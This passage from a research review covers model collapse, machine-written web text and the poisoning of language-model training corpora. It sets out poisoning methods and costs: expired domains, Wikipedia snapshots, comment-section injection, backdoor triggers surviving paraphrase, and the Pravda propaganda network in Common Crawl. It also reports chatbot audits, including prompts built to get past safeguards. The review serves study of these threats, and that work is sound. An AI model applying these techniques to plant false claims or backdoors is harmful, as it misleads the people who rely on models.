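A site counts as central if many well-linked sites link to it. The most central group includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and the least central is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. The two least central groups accounted for 79% of the growth since December 2021. Differences in language, page length and domain type explain little of the gap between central and peripheral sites.

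The 24% figure includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot only polished. It is less certain for languages other than English, where the main detector caught only 36% of machine-written text in tests. It also describes web pages rather than the text in a training corpus, which developers filter and reweight.

Given these limits, the estimate looks moderately reassuring under the theory. Less than half of the crawlable web is machine-written, and much older text remains online, so machine-written text seems to be adding to human text more than replacing it. At the recent rate of 10.8 percentage points a year, however, more than half of English-only pages would contain machine-written or machine-edited text by early 2028. The one-half threshold comes from work on simple learners, so crossing it would not mean that language models suddenly fail.

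The uneven spread may matter more for rare truths than for widely repeated ones. The history of a village club or the opening hours of a small museum may appear only on peripheral sites, where machine-written text is most common and has grown fastest. Visokay and colleagues did not study whether such facts are disappearing.

### Worse, narrower and false text

Text is worse if it is less coherent or resembles real writing less closely, narrower if it contains fewer different claims, and false if it contradicts the facts. Each can happen without the others. Suppose 990 of 1,000 travel guides to a town recommend its cathedral and ten recommend a small chapel. If chatbots write the next thousand guides and all of them recommend the cathedral, those guides may be well written and accurate, but their readers won't learn about the chapel from them.

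Narrowing tends to remove rare claims whether they are true or false, so it can make text more accurate. If 95% of documents give the right answer to a question and 5% give a wrong one, a chatbot that always writes the most common answer produces a corpus with no errors on that question. If the common answer is a misconception that only a few documents correct, the same chatbot repeats the misconception and leaves out the correction.

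A model can also produce false text without model collapse. In the OPT-125m experiment, the model trained only on real Wikipedia articles described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century".

Most of the experiments on language models used loss or perplexity to test whether text got worse. These averages can hide narrowing because rare claims contribute little to them. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data and estimated how well it had mastered each skill needed for school mathematics problems. The model improved at several skills it was already good at, such as solving problems about money, and got worse at weaker ones, such as algebra and scheduling. Average scores might not reveal such a split. In the same paper, two common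 methods of generating synthetic training examples slightly raised the average scores of three other models.

Some researchers expect the same to happen to what people and models know. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes *knowledge collapse* as a continuous narrowing of ideas, which recent theoretical work predicts will follow from model collapse. The paper presents differences between models as a protection. That protection could weaken over time because earlier theory, as described by Wu and colleagues, suggests that models that learn from one another may perform better but also become more alike.

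The evidence that factual claims are lost is still indirect. The lost glasses, the weakened skills and the shift towards high-probability text are all consistent with knowledge collapse, but none of these experiments measured how many different factual claims survived from one generation to the next. Counting them would require checking each claim for accuracy and treating paraphrases as one claim, because a model can vary its wording while repeating the same few facts.

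### A majority that nobody planned

Machine-written text can mislead a model even if model collapse stays mild. Suppose that 600 owners of gardening websites ask the same chatbot which of two treatments works against a plant disease, and each publishes its answer. The pages look independent because their owners and wording differ, but the answer comes from a single model. The result is a fabricated majority that nobody intended to create. If the chatbot was wrong, a model trained on these pages learns from 600 copies of the error, although together they are no better evidence than one page.

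An attacker could also benefit from this process. If a planted claim makes up 60% of the text on a question, and each new model learns only from answers the previous one wrote at a temperature of 0.5, the claim's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. On the real web, older text would slow this down, but the attacker would not have to write anything more. Shumailov and colleagues compare machine-written text to the output of content and troll farms, whose workers misled search engines until companies such as Google gave their articles lower rankings.

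The gardening pages would be harder to discount than a troll farm's articles. Like the printer reviews, they contain few signs of an unreliable source, and their owners are real.

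## How much planted text reaches models, and the case that the danger is overstated

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers put the false text into the training data themselves. Real attackers have to get it there from outside, and sceptics doubt that many succeed. They argue that crawlers miss most planted text, filters remove much of the rest, and honest text on the same subjects outweighs what remains. When a chatbot does repeat propaganda, they say its search tool found a bad page on a question that few reliable sources cover. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) adds that exaggerating the threat is itself harmful. The people running Kremlin campaigns overstate their influence to justify their budgets, and public alarm about disinformation can lower trust in accurate news.

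### From expired domains to comment sections

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could alter training datasets cheaply. The publishers of some image collections release only a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures. Some of these addresses are on expired domains, so anyone who buys such a domain controls what later developers download from it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two such collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which is 40,000 pictures in a collection of 400 million. Carlini's team also considered Wikipedia, which developers copy from periodic snapshots. A false edit enters a snapshot if it is online when the page is captured, even if editors remove it soon afterwards.

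Both attacks depend on a source that the attacker knows developers will use. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and that most of the rest are ordinary web pages. They asked whether an attacker could reach those pages through their comment sections. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the attack on stored pages from Common Crawl. With their method, HALFLIFE, they estimated the three factors in poison inclusion and multiplied them:

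| Stage | Share that passes | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | A scan of 181,857 crawled pages |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | Planted comments in place of real ones |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | Olmo 3's rules on format (28.8% pass), English (40.4% of those) and quality (47.1% of those) |

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of crawled pages.

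The planted comments were questions with short answers, averaging 37.5 words. They had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. The pass rate was 5.5% for pages with planted comments and 7.2% for pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. One test comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page passed every filter. Having a language model revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival. The filters accept or reject whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the rest of the page.

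At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, but an attacker could skip such pages. On pages with comment sections, about 4% of comments would reach the corpus, so 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 comments.

### What the estimate assumes

The 3.4% includes all pages with a comment system, even those where a stranger can't post. In a separate count of 372,883 such pages, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could use only these, the probability of inclusion would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters may also delete comments, which a simulation on stored pages can't measure. And because all the pages came from an existing crawl, the estimate doesn't account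 for the chance that the crawler won't return while the comment is online. However, the estimate could be too low for a commercial model if its developer's filters are looser than Olmo 3's.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would also have to comment on every page that has a comment section, which would mean about 68 million comments in a crawl of 2 billion pages.

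The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens each, while a planted comment has about 50. A better guide for beliefs is Graf and colleagues' experiment, in which roughly 5,000 short passages shifted the brand preferences of small models that had not yet been post-trained. Getting 5,000 comments into a corpus would take about 126,000 posts. Automated accounts could post that many, but the campaign would be much larger than the figure of 250 suggests.

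### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues found that advertising text almost never reaches a corpus, even though anyone can pay to place it on thousands of sites. A site's server sends only an empty space for the advertisement, and the visitor's browser then runs a program that fetches the content. Common Crawl stores the page without running the program. Of more than 1 million advertising units on stored pages, 93% were empty placeholders and none contained advertising text.

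The researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most advertisements then appeared, but 76% of the ad units were in frames from other sites, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. A small share had text within the page itself, all of it suggested search topics or stray program code. Advertisers' words therefore stayed out of the extracted text even when a crawler behaved like a browser.

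After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this step by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters meant to produce gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, the trigger for a backdoor in 6.7%, and claims that one brand was better than another in 65.3%.

A paraphrase is supposed to change the wording of a text and keep its meaning. A false claim is part of the meaning, so a paraphrase should keep it, but it can drop a string of random characters, which has no meaning. Paraphrasing is therefore a much better defence against backdoors than against a fabricated majority. It may even help the attacker by turning a casual comment into formal prose, which Li and colleagues found models learn from more readily.

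### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The best-known real operation that appears to target language models is the Pravda network. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 websites in dozens of languages that copy articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign interference, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them. One of the English sites averages 955 visitors a month, which is one reason researchers suspect the articles are meant for machines.

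*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted how many of these articles Common Crawl had stored. The archive held 37 articles from the network's main English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site added articles even faster than Common Crawl stored them, so the number missing from the archive also grew.

The increase is steep, but each monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, and the articles would have to pass a developer's filters. About 4% of the documents crawled for Olmo 3 remained after filtering and deduplication. At that rate, 40,000 articles would become about 1,500. NewsGuard counted 207 false claims across the network, so even if every remaining article made one of them, each claim would appear about seven times on average. This estimate is rough because English news articles may pass filters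 more often than the average page, deduplication would remove more of the articles copied from the same source, and the article count excludes the network's other languages.

Seven articles could not outweigh the coverage of a well-known subject. They might outnumber all other texts on an invented subject, though Chang and colleagues' work suggests that a model may retain little from so few exposures spread over a long training run. DFRLab, by contrast, says the articles will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers, and cites the 250-document experiment. But that experiment tested a backdoor rather than a contested claim, and many of the network's false claims concern a war that thousands of other sources cover.

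DFRLab also tested whether a model had learned propaganda already in the Common Crawl archive. It gave the opening sentences of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta without post-training, and compared the continuations with the originals. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times in 2023.

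A model is very unlikely to produce the same long passage by chance, so the article was almost certainly in Llama's training data. That doesn't mean Llama would tell a user that the laboratories exist. RT is a large outlet that publishes under its own name, so we can't infer much from its success about how a covert network of little-read sites would do.

DFRLab ran a similar test on Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, but could not get Llama to reproduce any articles from its site Reliable Russian News. Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023. Meta's filters may have removed them, or Llama may have trained on them without memorising their wording, especially if each appeared only once or twice. DFRLab rightly concludes that storage in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a page enters a model's training data, but a failed recall test can't prove that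 a text was absent.

Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media, and the design of its websites kept much of its text out of Llama's training data. Its articles, like advertisements, load only when a browser runs a program, so Common Crawl stored empty pages. Press releases on the same sites loaded without the program, and Llama reproduced one about a Chinese state television documentary almost verbatim.

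The Pravda network's articles are known to be in Common Crawl, but their presence in any model is an untested inference. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, and DFRLab knew of no sufficiently large open model with later data.

The articles may also reach a corpus through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian and Ukrainian editions contained 79% of the links and the English edition 7%. Many of the links supported biographies or lists of events, and a link doesn't show that the page repeats a falsehood. But if an editor copies a false claim into Wikipedia, a developer who blocks Pravda's sites will still train on it.

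*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed Russian-language training data that came from sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They believed nobody had previously filtered training data for state propaganda in this way, which suggests that other developers had relied on general quality filters.

### Deliberate junk in a published corpus

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced known junk text from the sites that produced it to a published corpus. Some website owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages use *tarpits*, programs that trap crawlers in endless generated text. Others send crawlers the output of Poison Fountain, a service that produces fluent text and computer code with deliberate errors. One of its news reports describes a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. Three annotators checked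 322 of the service's documents and found errors in 68%.

Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of the eight sites that the researchers checked. It stored nothing from the other five, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers. FineWeb is a public pretraining corpus built from Common Crawl. The team searched the parts of it that came from two earlier crawls, which had captured 36 pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes, and found one of those pages among more than 443 million documents. The team's reconstruction of FineWeb's filters passed 3% of such pages, which predicts about one in 36.

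One page of nonsense won't noticeably change a model, and the researchers did not train any models on the junk. The match is more useful as a check on method, because an estimate from reconstructed filters, the approach Graf and colleagues used for comments, came close to what happened in a real corpus. A single page is a very small test, though.

The choice of filters made an enormous difference to the more fluent junk. The table shows the share of pages that survived three developers' filters:

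| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The junk has an advantage in FineWeb and C4 partly because only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English. But none of the filters removed documents for being wrong. Most of the rejected junk failed a rule about how many words contain letters, and real technical documentation failed it even more often. In another test, changing only the punctuation raised the survival rate of tarpit text in FineWeb from 16% to 92%. Code from Poison Fountain would survive even more often if someone uploaded it to public repositories. It passed the filters for a code corpus 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code.

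These results weaken the argument that filtering keeps models safe. Filters do discard most planted pages, but they discard most honest ones too. If F planted and T honest pages address a question, and they survive at rates *f* and *t*, the planted share of the corpus is

F*f* / (F*f* + T*t*).

If planted and honest pages survive filtering at the same rate, the planted share doesn't change. Suppose the web has 300 planted pages and 100 honest ones on a question, and 5% of each survive. The corpus then has 15 planted pages and five honest ones, so the false majority is still 75%. Filtering helps against an attack that needs a minimum number of documents, such as a backdoor. It helps against a fabricated majority only if it removes planted pages at a higher rate than honest ones, or leaves too few pages for the model to learn from.

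### Two audits of the same network

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, also tested whether chatbots repeated Pravda's claims. It reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots did so in about a third of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit the following month and published a much lower figure. Their methods differed in almost every respect:

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
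|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false claims, with three prompts for each | 13 questions |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Yes-or-no questions |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repetition | Stating the claim as fact, or with only a warning to be cautious | Confirming the claim |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

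NewsGuard wrote its leading prompts as if the false claim were true. It asked why Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malicious, meaning they were written to make chatbots produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around their safeguards. An overall percentage therefore can't show how often ordinary questions led to false answers.

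The scoring also raised NewsGuard's figure, because it counted as misinformation any answer that repeated a claim, even if the answer urged caution. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard mixed up claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. This is only partly fair, since NewsGuard's published rules count an answer as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation. They also object that NewsGuard did not release all its prompts, which is harder to answer because nobody can repeat the audit without them.

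The audits also differed in date and choice of chatbots, which may explain some of the gap between their results. NewsGuard included Perplexity, Claude, Meta AI and others that Alyukov and colleagues did not test. By the time of the second audit, journalists had written about the first, so a search for these claims was more likely to find a correction. In November 2025 a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney put two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot, and UTS (2025) reported that both rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. This informal test is consistent with publicity having made corrections easier to find.

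The audits disagree much less about how often chatbots were exposed to the Pravda network's pages than about what chatbots did with them. The rate of false answers was nearly seven times as high in NewsGuard's audit, but the rate of links to Pravda was only one and a half times as high. Both audits found that search tools regularly brought up the network's pages on the questions they chose. The rate of false answers depends heavily on the prompts and scoring.

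NewsGuard's broader claim that 3.6 million propaganda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems" goes well beyond its data, since the chatbots in its audit cited only 92 different articles.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues offer data voids as an alternative explanation to LLM grooming. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea for search engines, which have to return something even when no reliable page answers a query. A chatbot that uses a search engine has the same problem. To test this explanation, Alyukov and colleagues asked both broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and questions about details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

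| Type of question | Responses | Responses linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's claims | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The researchers expected successful grooming to produce links on all kinds of questions. Broad questions produced none, so they concluded that data voids were the more likely cause.

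The pattern is clear, but the sample is small. The researchers asked each chatbot each question eight times and the answers hardly varied, so all 34 links came from five combinations of a chatbot and a question. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 and Grok-2 the other six.

Data voids also don't explain most of the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network. The audit doesn't show whether Gemini relied on other websites, relied on something in its training data, or guessed.

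A more basic problem is that grooming and data voids would produce the same pattern. If planted text works by outnumbering honest text, it should succeed on obscure questions and fail on well-covered ones, which is what the audit found. Planting works where there is a data void, so finding a void doesn't rule out planting. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda does not seem to aim at voids, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them. Propagandists can also create a void by inventing an event, since honest sources have no reason to write about it until someone debunks it.

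The sceptics have a stronger case that people rarely see such answers. A user has to ask a specific question about a poorly covered subject, and the chatbot then has to accept the bad source. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, most answers with a Pravda link did not endorse the claim. Of those 30, ten called it unverified and ten connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns. The other ten presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives an invented event more credit than it deserves.

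### Audits from 2026

Later audits produced very different figures, mostly because they used different questions. In October 2026 the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose subjects on which it had confirmed a data void, meaning a lack of reliable coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The problem evidently persisted in newer models. But the figure counts contested claims as well as false ones, and it applies only to questions about subjects GDI selected for their data voids.

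The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. The stories included a claim that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of responses endorsed the organisation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, 52% rejected or debunked them in some way, and 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that the model Demos had tested was retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant.

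Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found a lower rate, with chatbots naming Pravda as a source for two of their 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article on the network. The German version of Pravda had published more than 800,000 articles in three years. Audits that count every Russian state-controlled outlet find higher rates. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested 300 prompts in five languages and found that nearly one in five answers about the war in Ukraine referred to such an outlet, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*.

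The largest audit examined answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 responses from four AI assistants for a NATO research centre in Riga. They counted how often the answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced:

| Language of the answer | Share citing such sources |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
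| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

The share did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants search. The results also help refine the idea of a data void, because the Latvian answers were the best even though far less text exists in Latvian than in Russian. Scarcity alone therefore does not explain the problem. It seems to depend on how many of the available pages come from hostile outlets, which publish heavily in Russian.

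These percentages don't measure how many people see such answers. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month, or about one for every 900 residents. The project took survey data on how many people use chatbots for news, treated that number as monthly visits, and scaled it by Google search interest in Ukraine and the number of answers per visit. An error at any step affects the result. The project had no records of conversations, which only the chatbot companies hold.

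### Telling training from retrieval

Those who warn of grooming have shown that planted text gets into web archives and that chatbots with search tools cite it. Sceptics have shown that chatbots cite it mostly on narrow questions and that headline figures depend on how auditors question the chatbots. No audit has yet shown that a covert campaign changed a chatbot's answers through its training data.

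Some of the planted articles that chatbots cite are too recent to have been in their training data. In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, and one cited a Pravda article from 20 February. No developer could have collected the article, trained a model on it and released that model within a few weeks, so the chatbot must have found it by searching.

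An audit of older claims would need two comparisons. The auditors would choose false claims that the network published before the model's training data ended, and write equally plausible false claims on similar subjects that nobody had published. They would test the model on both sets with search switched off. If it accepted the published claims more often, the difference must have come from training. The auditors would then ask about the published claims twice with search switched on, once with the network's sites blocked and once with them available. The difference between the two results would measure the effect of retrieving the network's pages.

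Suppose a model with search off accepted 6% of the published claims and 5% of the unpublished ones. With search on, suppose it accepted 8% when the network was blocked and 30% when it wasn't. Almost all of the network's influence would come from retrieval, and blocking its sites would largely solve the problem. If the model instead accepted 25% of the published claims with search off, blocking the sites would leave most of the damage in place.

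Even if training clearly affected a model's answers, that would not prove the network was the cause, because its articles are copies and the model could have learned the same claim from RT or Telegram. Researchers would have to train two versions of an open model, one with the network's pages and one without, and count the honest and false documents on each claim. Kandpal and colleagues used this approach in their retraining experiment. A similar experiment on a recent crawl could show whether 40,000 archived articles have any effect on what a model says.

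## Whether a consistent falsehood is harder to reject than scattered errors

The number of planted documents doesn't show whether they agree with one another. Ten people who misremember a date will probably give several different dates, while ten articles written for one campaign will all give the same one. Some researchers expect training to filter out falsehoods, because true statements fit together and errors usually don't. Others think training filters out only inconsistency, and that a model learns a false claim as easily as a true one if every document makes the same claim. If they are right, training would filter out many honest mistakes but not a fabricated majority.

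### One false rule against many random errors

Krestnikov has tested this most directly. He generated problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives, with correct and incorrect solutions. In some corpora, each incorrect solution contained a random error. In others, one false rule produced every error on a given type of problem. One such rule, a × b = a × (b − 1), is as regular as real multiplication but makes 10 × 5 equal 40. He trained small language models from scratch on each corpus, so they had no other source of mathematical knowledge.

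The corpus behind his main result gave each problem one correct solution and one random error, so a model that only matched frequencies would favor the correct solution half the time. Anything above half has to come from regularities learned from other problems.

### How scattered errors make a model look truthful

Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the correct solution and to one incorrect solution. Krestnikov points out that this comparison favours the truth when errors can take several forms. Suppose half of all solutions are correct and the other half are wrong in ten equally common ways. A model that has learned only these proportions gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. The correct solution is ten times as probable as the wrong one in every pair, even though the wrong solutions together are as probable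 as the correct one.

This effect, *mass splitting*, can hide errors even when they make up a large majority of the solutions. If 90% of the solutions were wrong, split evenly among ten forms, each wrong form would have a 9% share and the correct solution 10%, so the model would still pass every pairwise test.

To remove the illusion, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his error generator could produce:

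share of the correct solution = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …).

In the example with ten forms, this gives 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or exactly 50%. The table shows how much the choice of measure mattered for the 86-million-parameter model trained on random errors:

| Measure | Result | Points above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the correct solution against all possible errors | 59.0% | 9.0 |
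| Share of the correct solution against the one error that occurred | 77.6% | 27.6 |
| Pairs in which the correct solution was more likely | 87.4% | 37.4 |

The model favoured the truth, and the share was almost the same (59.4%) with a second corpus. But the pairwise measures made this preference look three to four times as large as it was.

The summed measure can err in the other direction. An uncertain model spreads a little probability over many false strings, and their total can exceed the probability of the single correct one. Krestnikov tried the measure on Wikipedia paragraphs, which had an average of 2,764 possible false versions each. Models trained on unaltered paragraphs should have scored close to 100%, but scored between 2% and 6%. The mathematical problems had far fewer possible errors (about eight each in one test), so the distortion should be much smaller for them.

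Whether the errors are consistent may still matter for the smaller models. Those with 3.5 million to 26 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions on the summed measure. Training on random errors and training on a false rule led to different results only in the solutions the models generated themselves.

### What happened when the errors agreed

When one false rule produced the errors, the correct solution's share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to length, since the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among problems whose two solutions had the same length, the share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%, so the models had learned the false rule about as well as the true one.

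The result then depended on how often the false rule appeared in training. The 3.5-million-parameter model gave the false solution a higher probability in 53% of pairs when half of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 85% when 70% did. These figures are in line with the 72% and 90% reported earlier for shares of 60% and 80%. Mass splitting cannot explain them, because each problem had only one false solution.

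The difference also appeared in what the 86-million-parameter models wrote:

| Type of problem | Correct answers after random errors | Correct answers after one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Factoring | 70.4% | 38.3% |
| Equations | 61.0% | 45.7% |

Scattered errors did much less damage even when they outnumbered correct solutions. Krestnikov trained further 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one, two or four random errors for every correct solution:

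| Random errors per correct solution | Share expected from frequency matching | Actual share of the correct solution | Pairs in which it was more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 76.3% |

The first share is below 59.0% because this test used a somewhat different set of problems. As errors became more common, the correct solution's probability fell, but its lead over frequency matching grew from 6 to 16 points. Among solutions of similar length, the lead grew only from 7 to 11 points. Each figure is an average of just two training runs.

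Errors can survive even when a corpus contains several different false rules. If chance decides which false rule applies to a problem, the model cannot predict the next error. If the choice depends on something in the problem, such as whether the first number is even, the model can learn the pattern. Krestnikov compared random and learnable choices in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scoring the same false strings in both cases. The correct solution's share was 5 points above the frequency-matching value when the choice was random and 7 points below it when the choice was learnable. A propaganda campaign that told French readers one story and German readers another would also follow a learnable pattern.

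The correct solution was still more likely than the false solution that the pattern selected. The two corpora also differed in other ways, and Krestnikov has not established why the share fell below the frequency-matching value. The models with more than a billion parameters trained on less than half of their corpus.

In one exception, the models gave a false rule less probability than its frequency would predict, so consistency does not guarantee that a falsehood survives training. Krestnikov worked alone and without funding, and nearly all of his reliable results come from mathematics, where a computer can list every possible error. The main models read text one character at a time, but the smallest model also failed to reject false rules when he switched to ordinary tokens.

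### The compression hypothesis

Krestnikov began with the idea that models favour whatever is easiest to compress. A model's loss on a text measures how much information is needed to reconstruct the text with the model's help, so a better predictor is a better compressor. Suppose that 1,000 solutions each go wrong in one of eight equally likely ways. Recording the errors takes 3 bits per solution, or 3,000 bits in total. If one false rule produced all 1,000 errors, the model would need to store that rule only once, like the true rule. A model with limited capacity would therefore tend to drop random errors and keep both rules.

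As evidence for this, an earlier version of the paper reported how a 3.5-million-parameter model's preference for correct solutions changed as the number of false rules increased. With one false rule, the model preferred the correct solution in 46.6% of pairs. This rose to 77.6% with two rules applied at random, and to 88.3% with ten. Its explanation was that extra rules made the errors harder to compress.

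Mass splitting predicts the same jump even if compression plays no role. If half of the solutions are correct and one false rule produces the rest, a model that matches frequencies rates the correct and false solutions as equally likely. With two false rules, each has a 25% share, so the model prefers the correct solution in every pairwise comparison. When Krestnikov added up the false solutions, the correct solution's share stayed flat or fell as the pairwise scores rose. A second experiment, on the description length of the errors, had the same outcome.

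He now treats both experiments as negative controls and describes compression as a motivation rather than a measured mechanism, although the title still calls truth a "compression artifact". He has withdrawn claims from the first version that failed these checks. An earlier version also reported that even the smallest model preferred the truth when 90% of the training solutions were wrong. In the latest version, he no longer counts that result as evidence of a preference, because it came from pairs.

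### Evidence from other experiments

No other team appears to have repeated the whole experiment, but several have studied parts of it. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and corrupted some of the answers. The networks could memorise the corrupted answers and still solve uncorrupted problems perfectly. Regularisation, which discourages a network from relying on large or highly specific parameters, made the networks ignore the corrupted answers.

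Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training answers replaced by random wrong ones. At 80%, the networks answered new problems poorly because memorised errors interfered. But the networks' parameters also contained a regular wave pattern that encoded the true rule. When the researchers removed everything except that pattern, the networks solved new problems almost perfectly.

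At an error rate of 80%, the correct answer was still 28 times as common as any single wrong answer, because the errors were spread over 112 wrong answers. Each wrong answer had a share of about 0.7%, against 20% for the correct one. Neither team reports a test in which the wrong answers followed a rule of their own.

Researchers made that comparison in a different setting in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studies how strong models learn from weaker ones. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a model from the GPT-4 family, using science questions and three kinds of imperfect labels:

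| Source of the wrong labels | What the student classifier learned |
|---|---|
| A weaker classifier whose mistakes the student could reproduce | Little beyond the weaker classifier's accuracy, with many of its mistakes copied |
| Random flips, at the same overall accuracy | Substantially higher accuracy than the labels |
| The weaker classifier's labels with random flips added | Roughly the weaker classifier's accuracy |

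In the last case, the student ignored the random flips and kept the predictable mistakes. This strongly supports the contrast between scattered and consistent errors, because a flipped label could take only one wrong value, so the splitting of probability among several wrong answers cannot explain the result.

A simpler explanation than compression fits this evidence. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels on every kind of question are correct, and a student that follows the majority gets nearly everything right. If the errors are instead concentrated on the longest 20% of questions, every label there is wrong, and the same student copies them. The researchers also tested this case and found that students fitted errors on the longest questions much faster. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan,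 2024) reaches a compatible theoretical result, that a student corrects its teacher's mistakes when it cannot fit them without making additional errors.

### What coordination gives an attacker

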